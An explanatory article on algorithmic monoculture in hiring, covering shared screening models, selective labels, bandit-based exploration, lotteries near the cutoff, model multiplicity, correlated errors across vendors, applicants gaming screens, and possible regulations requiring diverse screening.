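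Employers could avoid most of this mistake just by recognising that a worker's rejections might all come from one shared screen, even if they don't know exactly which screens their competitors use. Suppose an employer thinks three rejections are equally likely to have come from one shared screen or from three independent ones. The right estimate is then about 20%, much closer to the 25% for a shared screen than to the 3.6% for independent ones, because a shared screen produces three rejections in a row far more often.

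## What employers do not learn about the applicants they reject

An employer that misjudges a rejected applicant rarely finds out. It sees how well the people it hired do their jobs, but not how the others would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the outcomes (labels) needed to check a screening model exist only for people who passed an earlier screen. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studied a company whose recruiters rejected 95% of applicants after reading their applications, so the company never learned how those people would have done in an interview, let alone on the job.

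An employer that sees outcomes only for the people it hires is more likely to correct an overestimate of a group of applicants than an underestimate. Suppose it hires only from groups that it expects to succeed at least half the time. If it believes that a group's success rate is 70% when the true rate is 40%, it hires from the group, sees most of the hires fail and lowers its estimate. If it believes that the rate is 40% when the true rate is 70%, it hires nobody from the group, so it gets no evidence of its mistake. Retraining the model on the employer's own hiring outcomes would not help, because they include nobody from the group.

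### How separate employers correct one another

Another employer may judge the same applicants differently and hire some of them. In the earlier example of two employers with independent screens, 21 of the 30 people who pass at one employer fail at the other. Hiring any of those 21 tests the other employer's decision to reject them. If the employers share a screen, everyone they hire has passed it, so their hires cannot test whether the screen was right to reject the others.

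An employer may discover by chance that it rejected a capable applicant, because another employer hired that person. This feedback is imperfect. Employers seldom publish performance reviews, so the first employer may see only a later CV showing that the person held a similar job for three years. Such discoveries are rarer when employers' errors are correlated, because the other employer is more likely to have rejected the same capable people.

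### A simulation of shared and separate learning

Hedden and Raghavan think this failure to learn is perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. They study it with a multi-armed bandit, a model of repeated choice in which decision-makers see only the result of the option they choose. They have to balance exploitation (choosing what has worked best so far) against exploration (trying something uncertain that might be better). In hiring, the options could be types of applicant, such as graduates and self-taught programmers.

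The simulation has five steps:

1. Two options each have a fixed chance of success, which nobody knows.
2. Everyone sees the same small number of starting results for each option.
3. In each of 1,000 rounds, a decision-maker takes the option with the higher average so far.
4. Under monoculture, decision-makers see all earlier results. Under polyculture, they belong to separate groups and see only the starting results and those of their own group.
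5. At the end, an observer pools all the results. Learning has failed if the better option does not have the higher average.

A failure begins with bad luck. Suppose option A succeeds 80% of the time and option B 60%, but A succeeds in only one of its two starting tries and B in both. The next five rounds might go like this:

| Round | Choice | Result | A's record | B's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
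| Start | | | 1 of 2 (50%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| 1 | B | Failure | 1 of 2 (50%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| 2 | B | Success | 1 of 2 (50%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| 3 | B | Failure | 1 of 2 (50%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| 4 | B | Success | 1 of 2 (50%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| 5 | B | Success | 1 of 2 (50%) | 5 of 7 (71%) |

In these five rounds, B succeeds exactly as often as its true rate predicts, which keeps it ahead. A's record cannot improve because nobody tries A. If ties go to B, A gets another try only if B's average drops below 50%. The chance of that ever happening is (0.4/0.6)³, or about 30%, so in about 70% of runs that start this way, nobody tries A again.

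If five separate groups start from the same results, the chance that none of them ever tries A again is only 17%. A group that returns to A will usually stay with it, because A really is better, and the observer can then learn from that group's results which option to prefer.

Hedden and Raghavan found that learning failed more often with a shared record than with separate groups, whatever the number of starting results, and that it failed less often as the number of groups grew. They also proved a general result for long runs. If a shared record with certain starting results has probability *p* of settling on the worse option for good, the observer of *k* separate groups with the same start fails with probability at most about *p*^*k*.

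Separate groups don't help if the starting results are bad enough. If A had failed both times and B had succeeded at least once, A's average would stay at zero and B's could never fall that low, so every group would ignore A forever. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) proves a similar result for any number of options tried once each. If only one succeeds, decision-makers who always take the option that looks best will choose it forever. Employers that use different models could have the same problem if the models learned the same errors about some applicants from similar data.

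The proof also concerns what an observer could learn, not how good the decisions are. Each separate group is as likely to get stuck on the worse option as a single shared group would be, so polyculture does not improve the average decision in the long run. Decisions improve only if someone compares the groups' results and the groups act on the comparison.

### When employers learn without trying to

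Decision-makers who never explore on purpose can still learn a lot if the cases they face are varied enough. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (2017) simulated a choice among five options in which the best one depended on the features of each case. With few features, an algorithm that always took the best-looking option was likely to stop choosing one of them because of poor early estimates. With many features, it performed very well. Similarly, an employer that underrates self-taught programmers might still hire one with ten years of relevant experience, and so learn something about the others.

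*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) found that an algorithm that always takes the best-looking option also works well when there are many options. According to Stanford HAI's *When “Greedy” Is Good*, however, the algorithm soon narrows its choices to a few options and experiments only with those. That may suit an employer, which needs only enough good workers to fill its jobs, but it can leave equally good types of applicant untried.

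Competition for workers also makes employers try some lower-ranked candidates, because employers that share a ranking can't all hire the same people. Hedden and Raghavan simulated this with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring. Every firm started with five past results for each candidate, the same five for all firms under monoculture and a different five for each firm under polyculture. After each round, all firms saw how everyone who had been hired performed. Firms made better hires overall under polyculture, and an observer with all the firms' information made fewer mistakes about which candidates were best.

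Much of this advantage may come from separate firms' extra starting information. Ten separate firms would have 50 starting results per candidate between them, against five under monoculture. For a candidate who succeeds half the time, the extra results reduce the standard error of the estimated success rate from 22 percentage points to 7. When Hedden and Raghavan gave every firm all the starting results, the firms hired much better than separate firms did, and the observer did about equally well. In this simulation, pooling information therefore worked better than keeping it separate.

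### An algorithm that gives a bonus for uncertainty

An employer can also choose some applicants partly to learn about them. Li and colleagues tested this idea on 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in fields such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. They trained two models on applications from 2016 and 2017, then compared the models' choices with those of the company's recruiters on applications from January 2018 to April 2019.

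One model, the standard kind, picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The other added a bonus for uncertainty to each prediction, a method known as an upper confidence bound. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 past interviewees with one background got a job, compared with 5 of 20 with a second, less familiar background. A standard model ranks the first background higher, by 30% to 25%. If the bonus is one standard error, the scores become 31.4% and 34.7%, so the company interviews people with the second background. If another 80 of those interviews produce 20 hires, the second score falls to 29.3% and the model goes back to picking people with the first background. If the original 25% estimate was too low, the company would find out from the extra interviews.

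| | Recruiters | Standard model | Model with uncertainty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of interviewees hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |
| Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |

Both models picked people the company was far more likely to hire, but they had opposite effects on diversity. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants, so the company had less data about them and the bonus tended to be larger. A version without data on race, ethnicity or gender still chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did.

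If Black and Hispanic applicants are treated as one group, all three methods would fail the four-fifths rule. That group's chance of an interview was 0.69 times that of other applicants when recruiters chose, and 0.29 times when the standard model did. When the model with the bonus chose, other applicants had 0.47 times the chance of Black and Hispanic applicants, so an employer that adopted it might face complaints from those other applicants.

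Both models chose many people whom the company had never interviewed, so Li and colleagues estimated the hiring rates in the table from interviewed applicants with similar records. This is reasonable here because recruiters saw little that the researchers did not. The company had also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were more lenient than others. Applicants who passed with strict recruiters did no better in later interviews than those who passed with lenient ones. Among borderline applicants, those whom the model with the bonus rated highly were more likely to be hired, and also more likely to be Black or Hispanic. If one model had applied the same pass mark to everyone, the researchers could not have made these comparisons, because there would have been no lenient decisions to learn from.

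The study's main weakness is that it measures an applicant's quality by whether the company hired them. If the company's interviewers were prejudiced, a model could learn their prejudice from these decisions. The researchers had performance ratings and promotion records for only a few workers, and these gave some sign that the people the models chose also did well in the job. The study also used past data, so the model with the bonus could learn only from applicants whom recruiters had interviewed.

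### Pooling results across employers

Defenders of shared screening can reply that a vendor with many clients could learn how untested kinds of applicants perform much more efficiently than separate employers could. Estimating a success rate of about 50% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 96 hires. A hundred employers with separate records would each need that many, whereas a vendor that pooled their results would need about one hire from each. But the vendor would need clients to report how their hires performed, and the jobs would have to be similar enough for one client's results to be useful to another.

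*Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning* (Gao and Bai, 2025) found both a benefit and a danger in pooling hiring results. In its experiments, ten managers repeatedly chose which of ten groups to hire from, and saw either only their own results or everyone's. The managers were simulated learners, copies of the language model GPT-4o, or people drawn from 2,000 recruited online. In one version a single group was the most productive, and in the other all ten were equally productive.

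| Managers | Rounds | Gain in successful hires from pooling when one group was best | Hiring with pooled results when all groups were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated learners | 1,000 | 2.1% | A few groups got over half of all hires |
| GPT-4o | 200 | 4.75% | One group got about 80% of hires |
| People | 50 | 17.0% | One group got over half of final-round hires in more than 78% of trials |

When one group was best, pooling results helped managers find it sooner, by about 170 rounds for the simulated learners. When all groups were equal, early luck made one look better, and managers who pooled results all saw the same misleading ones. Simulated learners who kept their results separate gave each group about 10% of hires. Those who pooled them gave some groups less than 1%, even though their decision rule explored by trying each group about as often as that group seemed likely to be the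 best.

This concentration did not make the simulated learners' hires worse, because the groups were equally productive. It harmed only the groups that managers stopped hiring, so an employer that checked the quality of its hires would see nothing wrong. Optimistic starting beliefs and more exploratory decision rules reduced the concentration but did not remove it. The experiments probably exaggerate it, because any number of managers could hire from the same group at once, while real employers run out of people to hire.

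### Why one employer has little reason to explore

Exploration initially puts the employer that does it at a disadvantage. In the study by Li and colleagues, the uncertainty bonus led to about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the standard model. An employer might make up for those lost hires later, since exploring algorithms also learned more effectively when Li and colleagues simulated changes in applicants' potential. But the researchers found no reports of companies using such algorithms.

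When an employer hires an untried type of applicant, much of the later benefit may go to other employers. Suppose that hiring this type has a 20% chance of earning an employer £5,000 more than its usual choice and an 80% chance of earning £5,000 less, and that a single hire shows which is true. The expected cost of that hire is £3,000. Each later vacancy then brings an expected gain of £1,000, because there is a 20% chance that the employer has found a better type of worker. An employer with only one later vacancy would therefore expect to lose £2,000 by experimenting. If 50 employers each had one later vacancy and all saw the result, their combined expected gain would be £50,000 for the same £3,000, but each would prefer another to go first. Competitors might also bid up the pay of such workers, which would further reduce the first employer's gain.

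A vendor could spread the burden of experimenting across its clients, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that users would accept this. They compare it to buying a car that is probably worse to gather information for future customers. A recruiter who asks for the best candidates wants them now, and might move to a vendor that does not experiment. Some applicants would lose out too, because some interviews would go to candidates whose suitability is uncertain instead of to more promising ones. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (2018) examines the related concern that exploration can unfairly burden particular people or groups.

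Hedden and Raghavan point out that a shared system can still succeed if only a small fraction of its users like taking risks or do not strictly follow its recommendations. A recruiter who interviews people with low scores could provide evidence about them, but the shared model would improve only if the employer reported the results to the vendor. An employer that found good workers among the people its competitors' software rejects might prefer to keep that to itself.

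## Randomised and deliberately varied screening

Employers that share a screen can still reach different decisions about the same applicant. Each could choose some interviewees at random, use a different model of equal accuracy, or train its model on different data and have it assess different information about applicants. These methods differ widely in how many rejected applicants they reach and how much they reduce accuracy.

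### Lotteries near the cutoff

Jain and colleagues think that people with a claim to a scarce opportunity should have some chance of getting it, and they describe a weighted lottery. The employer draws one applicant at a time, and each person's chance in a draw is their score divided by the total score of everyone not yet drawn. Someone with a score of 0.8 is twice as likely to be drawn next as someone with 0.4, and everyone with a positive score has some chance of being selected.

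The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that in such a lottery someone with a very weak claim would sometimes beat someone with a very strong one. For example, a patient with a 1% chance of survival could get a kidney ahead of one with a 99% chance. Jain and colleagues therefore also propose a partial lottery, in which the strongest candidates get places automatically and people near the cutoff enter a lottery for the rest.

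Suppose the same 100 people apply to four employers that share one ranking and have 20 interviews each. Each employer interviews the top 15 and draws the other five at random from the next 20, so each of these 20 borderline applicants has a 25% chance at each employer. If the employers draw separately, a borderline applicant's chance of at least one interview is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. If the vendor makes one draw for all four, the chance stays at 25%, because every employer interviews the same five people. A vendor that added randomness to its scores once, then stored the results and reused them for every employer, would therefore change which applicants are rejected everywhere without reducing their number.

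The loss of accuracy depends on how quickly applicant quality falls down the ranking. Suppose the top applicant has a 70% chance of being suitable, and each later applicant's chance is half a percentage point lower than the one before. The table compares three ways for the four employers to fill their interviews, with each employer making its own draw.

| How each employer chooses 20 people | Suitable people among the 20 | People interviewed by at least one employer |
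|---|---|---|
| Top 20 scores | 13.1 | 20 |
| Top 15, then five drawn from the next 20 | 12.9 | 29 |
| Weighted lottery among all 100 | 9.9 | 58 |

Under the partial lottery, each employer interviews 1.4% fewer suitable people, and nine more people get an interview somewhere. The full lottery gets interviews for many more people, but employers interview about a quarter fewer suitable people. Both lotteries leave some people worse off. People ranked 16th to 20th would each get four interviews without a lottery, but under the partial lottery they have a 32% chance of getting none. Anyone ranked 36th or lower gains nothing from the partial lottery, even if the shared screen ranked them there by mistake.

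The partial lottery also makes a single rank matter too much. Moving up from 16th to 15th raises an applicant's chance of an interview at each employer from 25% to 100%. Research funders that use partial lotteries have the same problem. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) uses reviews from two AI conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation to show that changing one review by one point can shift a candidate's chance by more than 30 percentage points. It proposes letting the chance change gradually with the score. For example, an employer could interview all of the top ten, then lower the chance by five percentage points per rank, from 97.5% for the 11th applicant to 2.5% for the 30th. This also fills 20 interviews. On the assumptions above, it reduces the number of suitable interviewees by 0.6%, which is less than under the partial lottery, but it reaches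 26 people instead of 29.

### Choosing who enters the draw

A lottery does the most good and the least harm where the ranking is least reliable, which is not always near the cutoff. Jain and colleagues compared several ways of choosing who enters the lottery, using 2003 Swiss records of people who had lost their jobs. Their models predicted who would stay unemployed for at least a year, so that a support programme could take the quarter of people most at risk. On average, 63.3% of those with the highest predictions stayed unemployed that long, compared with 44% of everyone in the data. Filling half the places by lottery among people near the cutoff lowered the programme's success in picking the right people by only 0.8%.

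A second method randomises only among people for whom the model's predictions are uncertain. Jain and colleagues trained 11 versions of each model, each on a random half of the data. People ranked in the top quarter by all 11 versions got a place, and those ranked there by only some versions entered a lottery weighted by the number of versions that did so. With one type of model, a random forest, the lottery filled 32% of the places, but the share of correct choices fell only from 64.3% to 64.1%. Randomising the same number of places near the cutoff lowered it to 63.7%.

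The third method is for people unlike almost anyone in the training data, because predictions about them may be unreliable even when every version of the model agrees. It took the places that such people would have received and assigned them by lottery among the whole group. With a logistic regression, this redistributed only 1.2% of the places but lowered the share of correct choices from 63.1% to 62.7%, a loss of about one correct choice for every three places redistributed.

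The same paper simulated several decision-makers with slightly different views of each candidate. With three or more decision-makers, the share of people rejected by all of them fell by more than 20% under the best partial lottery that lowered expected accuracy by about 2%. None of these results comes from an employer that used a lottery, and predicting who will be unemployed for a long time is a different task from predicting who will do good work.

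### When a better applicant loses the draw

A lottery will sometimes reject a better applicant in favour of a worse one, and the Swiss results show a small but real loss from this. How often it happens depends on how well the ranking predicts quality. Suppose scores and true quality both follow normal distributions, with a correlation of 0.5. The applicant ranked 18th out of 100 is then better than the one ranked 33rd only 58% of the time, so choosing between them by rank is only slightly better than choosing at random. The applicant ranked 5th is better than the one ranked 90th 89% of the time, and a draw between those two would be hard to defend.

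Jain and colleagues argue that an employer who randomises may lose less accuracy than it seems to, because the scores are uncertain. That uncertainty is a good reason to randomise among close candidates, but a better reason to learn more about them. If a short work sample could separate the 18th applicant from the 33rd at a reasonable cost, the employer should use it before holding a lottery. A lottery makes most sense when further evidence would cost more than it is worth, or when the employer wants to test its screen by hiring people it would otherwise miss.

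Jain and colleagues argue that the inconsistency of human recruiters is no substitute for deliberate randomisation, because it is not evenly spread. Recruiters often disagree with one another and with their own earlier decisions, but if most of them share a prejudice, their decisions will still disadvantage the same group most.

It is unclear whether job applicants would accept a lottery. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) cites surveys in which most PhD-level scientists supported randomised selection in grant funding. But scientists who apply for grants also review them, so they know how unreliable the scores are, whereas job applicants see much less of how an employer chose.

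### Equally accurate models that disagree

Employers can also vary their decisions without any draw, by using different models. Two models that each judge 80 of 100 applicants correctly may be wrong about the same 20 people or about two separate groups of 20. When equally accurate models disagree about individuals, researchers call this model multiplicity. They call the full set of these models the Rashomon set, after a film in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of a killing. Creel and Hellman suggest that each decision-maker pick a model from this set at random. If the models disagree enough, people whom one employer rejects would have a real second chance at the next, and no employer would have to accept a less accurate screen.

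Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, tested how much variety this gives in practice. They used hospital data to choose 250 of 1,000 patients for a care programme, and counted patients as suitable if they would have several chronic illnesses the following year. In the case shown here, 32% of patients were suitable. The researchers used each of four methods to produce about 1,000 or more models, all with nearly the same accuracy, and compared the patients the models chose. The last row shows the results for a single model with a lottery near the cutoff.

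| What differs between the models | Models | Distinct selections of patients | Chance that two selections treat a patient alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about each patient | 1,674 | 502 | 95% |
| Sample of training data | 997 | 997 | 97% |
| Order of the training data | 959 | 75 | 99% |
| Small changes to the model's weights | 999 | 54 | 99% |
| Nothing (one model with a lottery) | 1 | 1,000 | 94% |

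At 97% agreement, two models that each choose 250 patients have 235 of them in common. Hundreds of technically different models can therefore leave out almost the same people. Any one model missed about 32% of the suitable patients, largely because there were more suitable patients than places. Between 10% and 30% of suitable patients got no place from any of the models that a given method produced.

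Jain and colleagues also calculated how much variety would be possible in principle. If two sets of 250 patients were drawn at random from all the sets with as many suitable people as the models found, a patient would get the same result in both only 80% of the time in this case, and about 75% on average across the cases they studied. Nobody could do this in practice, because it requires knowing in advance who is suitable. The lottery is a fairer comparison, and it gave slightly more variety than any of the four methods while lowering the suitable share of those chosen from 87.7% to 86.9%.

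Every equally good model also predicted less illness for Black patients than for equally sick White patients, even though none of the models used race. Choosing among these models at random would not have removed that disadvantage, because they all produced it.

These results may not carry over exactly to hiring. How much models disagree depends partly on their type. In the Swiss data, 39% of people ranked in the top quarter under some of the 11 decision trees but not others, compared with 7% for logistic regressions. But the decision trees were less accurate than the random forests, so an employer that chose them for their variety would give up some accuracy.

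### Changing the vendor, the training data or the inputs

Changing vendor helps an employer differ from its competitors only to the extent that the new model makes different mistakes. Suppose two vendors' models each wrongly reject 20% of suitable applicants. If their errors are independent, a suitable applicant rejected by the first model has an 80% chance of passing the second. If the errors have a correlation of 0.56, as Hossain and colleagues found for three leading models on one test, that chance is 35%.

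Training each employer's model on its own staff doesn't guarantee variety either. The models that pymetrics trained this way for its clients still tended to reject the same people. According to Bommasani and colleagues, an employer influenced its model mainly by choosing which employees served as good examples, and every model assessed an applicant on largely the same game results.

Bone and colleagues found that language models from ten developers agreed much more after post-training, and they suggest that companies create their own data for this stage instead of relying on common public datasets. They did not test the idea, and a company would have to remove shared faults, such as the preference for younger applicants, without losing the better judgement that post-training also seems to bring. Few employers train their own models, so the work would fall mainly to vendors, and each vendor's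 clients would then share the model it produced.

Using different inputs addresses errors that changing the model cannot, because any two models that read the same CV lack the information it leaves out. If missing information accounts for half of the variance in each model's errors, those errors will have a correlation of 0.5 even when everything else about the models is independent. An employer that judges a work sample while its competitor reads CVs avoids this shared source of error. The hospital results support this, since models that used different facts disagreed more than models that differed only in their training. However, somebody has to collect the extra information, and applicants may have to complete a new test for every employer.

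### Training several models on one dataset

Many vendors have only one large dataset. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether a developer can use it to train several accurate models that rarely all get the same person wrong. They study yes-or-no decisions with a fixed right answer and count a joint failure when all *k* models get a person wrong, so agreement on right answers does not count against the models.

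The simplest method is to train each model on a separate part of the data. If a model trained on one random sample misclassifies a given person with probability *q*, then *k* models trained on separate samples of the same size all misclassify that person with probability *q*^*k*. With *q* = 0.2 and three models, this is 0.8%. Keeping each of the three models as accurate as before takes three times as much data, but splitting can help even when the amount of data is fixed. Cohen and colleagues point to an earlier result for data without errors, in which two models trained on separate halves have a better guarantee against joint failure than one model trained on everything and used twice. Each model may be less accurate, so an employer would give up some accuracy to protect applicants.

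Retraining on the same data can also work if mistakes about a person come mainly from chance in the training process, such as the random numbers, or seed, with which it starts. Cohen and colleagues prove this for methods that are pointwise replicable. With such a method, two training runs that use the same seed but different samples give the same answer about any given person with probability at least 1 − *ρ*. For most samples, the chance that *k* runs with fresh seeds all get the person wrong is then at most

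(2*q* + √*ρ*)^*k*.

The proof defines a seed's usual answer as the one it gives for most samples. A seed whose usual answer is wrong must err on at least half of all samples, so if the overall error rate is *q*, at most a fraction 2*q* of seeds have a wrong usual answer. With probability at least 1 − √*ρ*, the sample drawn makes at most a fraction √*ρ* of seeds depart from their usual answers. For such a sample, each run with a fresh seed fails with probability at most 2*q* + √*ρ*, and the runs are independent once the sample is fixed. If *q* is 0.1 and *ρ* is 0.01, then for at least 90% of samples, the probability that four runs all fail is at most 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%.

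A method designed to give stable answers can still produce variety because its answers are stable across samples but vary with the seed. It also needs a lot of data, since the amount required grows at least roughly with 1/*ρ*². Cohen and colleagues conclude that splitting the data is usually more practical unless a developer wants replicability for some other reason.

Reruns and new seeds cannot supply information that the data lack. Suppose 1% of good employees come from an unusual background, and a model can learn that such people are suitable only by seeing one of them. A sample of 100 good employees has a 37% chance of including none. Reducing that chance to 1% takes 458 employees, and reducing it to 0.1% takes 687. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the amount of data must grow in proportion to log(1/*γ*) to push the chance of joint failure for a given person below *γ*.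 Training more models on the original sample does not remove this requirement. A model can accept only a few kinds of people it has never seen without making too many mistakes, so even several models together will probably miss the right kind.

The best argument for separate training data is that an unusual background is less likely to be missing from every employer's sample. If four employers each train on their own 100 employees, the chance that all four samples lack the background is 1.8%, compared with 37% for a single shared sample of 100. This assumes that the employers have hired such people. If all four have always rejected them, four datasets are no better than one.

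A shared foundation model can undo some of the benefit. Suppose half of the available foundation models would lead to a 40% chance of misjudging a certain applicant, and the other half to no chance. If four employers each pick a foundation model independently and train it separately, the chance that all four get the applicant wrong is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If they share one but still train it separately, the chance is half of 0.4⁴, or 1.28%, eight times as high. The average error rate is 20% in both cases.

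Hiring is harder than the setting these proofs assume. There may be no single right answer about an applicant, and employers' records of who did well contain mistakes that every model trained on them could learn. Models with independent errors also give unsuitable applicants more chances to pass. If each of four models wrongly accepts 10% of unsuitable people, such a person has a 34% chance of passing at least one, compared with 10% if all four employers share one model. The employers together wrongly accept the same number of applications in both cases, but from more people when the errors are independent.

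### Gaming one screen or many

When employers share a screen, an applicant who learns which phrases raise its scores can use them with all of them, and the scores may then become a weaker measure of who is suitable. Hedden and Raghavan discuss a model in which applicants choose between gaming, which raises their score on one measure by a lot, and real improvement, which raises their score on every measure by a little.

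Suppose gaming one screen adds 10 points to an applicant's score on that screen, while the same effort spent learning a skill adds 3 points on every screen. If five employers share one screen, gaming it adds 10 points at each employer, compared with 3 from the skill. If they use five different screens, gaming one adds 10 points at one employer, while the skill adds 3 at each, or 15 in total. An applicant who needs only one job may still prefer the 10 points. If the employers instead share a score that averages the five screens, gaming one screen adds only 2 points at each employer, less than the 3 from learning the skill.

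Varying the screens gives no protection against gaming if they all reward the same trick. In tests by Pagan and colleagues, nine commercial models generally favoured cover letters worded like the job advert. An applicant could use that tactic with many vendors at once, and rewording the letters with a chatbot takes almost no effort.

Hedden and Raghavan also consider the opposite worry, that a shared screen leaves applicants too little room to improve their chances. If employers share one stored score, revising a CV or practising will not help a rejected applicant do better at the next company. An algorithm that responds to new qualifications would solve this over several years, but it would not help someone who needs work this month while an old score is still in use.

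Varied screens give applicants more scope to improve their chances through effort, but some have more time and money to prepare than others. Hedden and Raghavan imagine that half of all American colleges accept only the SAT admissions test and the other half only the ACT. A student with the time and money to prepare for both can apply everywhere, while others have to choose. If every college accepted both tests, that student would lose the advantage. In hiring, people with money could similarly pay for coaching on several kinds of assessment. Unemployed people might also benefit, since they may have more time to prepare than applicants who already have a job.

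Separate lotteries also reward people who apply widely. A borderline applicant with a 25% chance at each employer has a 94% chance of at least one interview after ten applications, compared with 25% for someone who can manage only one. A single shared draw would give both a 25% chance.

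## Rules that would require diverse screening

An employer that shares a screen with its competitors bears little of the harm when all of them reject the same person, so it may have no reason of its own to choose a different screen. A diversity requirement would supply that reason by obliging employers or vendors to keep screening decisions from depending too heavily on one model or on similar models. Neither US federal law nor the EU's AI Act contains such a requirement, but legislators could write one in several ways.

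| Requirement | Who must comply | What a regulator must measure |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on market share | Vendors, or the suppliers of their foundation models | Share of a sector's applications that each company or model screens |
| Limit on correlation | Vendors, and employers that build their own screens | How often two systems reject the same people or make the same mistakes |
| Mandatory randomisation | Employers | Each applicant's chance in the draw, and the result |
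| Guaranteed human review | Employers | How many rejected people get a review, how long it takes and how often it changes the result |

### A cap on one vendor or model

According to Hedden and Raghavan, Creel and Hellman would outlaw dominance by any single company or algorithm in a sector of hiring or lending. Limiting a company's share of a sector would have different effects from limiting an algorithm's share, because one company can train a separate model for each client, and several companies can sell products built on the same model.

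Suppose a law bars any model from screening for more than a quarter of employers. Four models split the market equally, and each rejects half of its applicants. If the models decide independently, someone who applies to four employers at random has about a 17% chance of rejection everywhere, compared with 50% if every employer uses the same model. The chance would be 6.25% if the four employers all used different models, but some of them will usually share one. If different models' decisions have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for partly shared decisions gives about 33%.

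The law would also have to define a sector. A vendor might screen for only 20% of a country's hospitals but for all four hospitals in one town, and a national cap would not help a nurse there who cannot move.

Vendors could evade a cap on models by selling near-copies under different names. In the hospital data that Jain, Wang and colleagues used, models that differed only in the order of their training data chose almost the same patients. A cap on companies is harder to evade this way, but it forces the most successful vendor to turn clients away, even if its product is the best.

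### Why market share is a poor measure

Competition regulators often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares in percentage points. A single vendor scores 10,000, and four equal vendors score 2,500. But suppose the single vendor's models decide independently for each employer, while the four vendors' models have a correlation of 0.5. If every employer rejects half its applicants, someone who applies to four employers is rejected by all of them 6.25% of the time with the single vendor and 28% of the time with the four vendors.

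Bommasani and colleagues warn that market concentration will not be an accurate measure of systemic rejection. In the pymetrics data, one vendor's separately trained models agreed more than chance would predict but much less than copies of a single model would.

Customer counts can also include employers that never use the AI. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports on a lawsuit in which Workday, the defendant, says the applicants' statements concern 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed AI features and nearly 500 that had not. By that count, about 18% had switched one on. If the same share held among the 40% of Fortune 500 companies that use Workday, only about 7% of the Fortune 500 would be using those features. The employers in the lawsuit are not a random sample, but the gap shows how much a cap based on customer numbers could overcount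 the employers that use the AI.

### A limit on correlation

A limit on the correlation between systems' decisions would address repeated rejection directly. A regulator could run the same panel of applicants through each system and compare the results, much as pymetrics ran about 1,000 people through 495 models. Comparing 100 systems would involve 4,950 pairs, which is easy for software but not for systems in which recruiters make some of the decisions.

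The main difficulty is that accurate screens agree. Suppose half of all applicants are suitable and two screens each judge a share *a* of them correctly, with independent errors. The correlation between their decisions is then

(2*a* − 1)².

If half of applicants are suitable and two screens each judge applicants with 90% accuracy and independent errors, the correlation between their decisions is 0.64. A legal limit of 0.3 on this correlation would force both screens below about 77% accuracy, or make them err on different people on purpose. The limit should therefore apply to errors, but to find those a regulator must know who would have done the job well, and employers rarely learn this about people they reject.

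Vendors could also add noise to their scores before a test, or argue for a panel of very similar applicants, because any two systems would agree less on them. To prevent this, a regulator would have to choose the panel and check that the vendor tests the same version it sells.

### Draws and human review

A randomisation rule could require employers to fill a fifth of their interview slots by drawing at random from applicants near the cutoff. In the earlier example with four employers, a similar draw reduced each employer's number of suitable interviewees by 1.4%. The rule must require each employer to run its own draw, since a shared draw would leave just as many people rejected by every employer.

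An auditor can check a draw if the employer records each applicant's chance of an interview beforehand. If 400 people each had a 25% chance, about 100 should get an interview, and fewer than 83 would be suspicious. An employer that gives the winners token interviews and never hires them is harder to detect. A low hiring rate among the winners is weak evidence of this, because people near the cutoff should do somewhat worse than those at the top if the ranking is any good.

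Human review gives applicants a second opinion without changing the screen. Suppose four employers share a screen that rejects half of all applicants, and reviewers at each employer independently pass 10% of the rejected applications they read. If reviewers read every rejected application, the share of applicants rejected by all four employers falls from 50% to 33%. If only one in ten rejected applicants asks for reviews, it falls to 48%. A right to review that applicants must invoke therefore does little to reduce repeated rejection unless many of them use it.

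Reading every rejected application takes a lot of staff time. An employer that rejects 5,000 of its 10,000 applicants would need 833 hours to spend ten minutes on each rejection. Employers could comply by having someone confirm the software's result in a few seconds, so a regulator would need to check how long reviews take and whether reviewers see the score first.

EU data-protection law already gives people a right to human intervention in some decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to a vendor's hiring score, but the court did not rule on hiring.

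### Algorithmic pluralism

Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2024) set out a broader aim in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, their term for a state in which no set of algorithms severely limits people's access to opportunity. The idea comes from the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin, who uses "bottleneck" to mean a decision point that people must pass to reach many opportunities. A bottleneck is more severe if it controls more opportunities and is harder to get around. It can still be legitimate if it tests something the work requires, as a medical licence does.

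Different algorithms can also create a severe bottleneck. If 20 employers use 20 unrelated models that all reject people without a degree, a cap on market share wouldn't help someone without one. Dropping the degree requirement, or accepting a work sample instead, would open more jobs to that person. Pluralism is therefore a way to decide which screens need attention first, but it doesn't give regulators a numerical limit to enforce.

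### What existing law covers

American disparate-impact law lets applicants challenge a hiring method that has an adverse impact on a protected group, even if nobody intended it. It does not help people whom a screen rejects at every employer for reasons unrelated to a protected trait such as race, sex or age. It can also miss an unequal result that builds up across employers, as in the earlier example, where two employers each passed both groups at the same rate but one group found fewer jobs.

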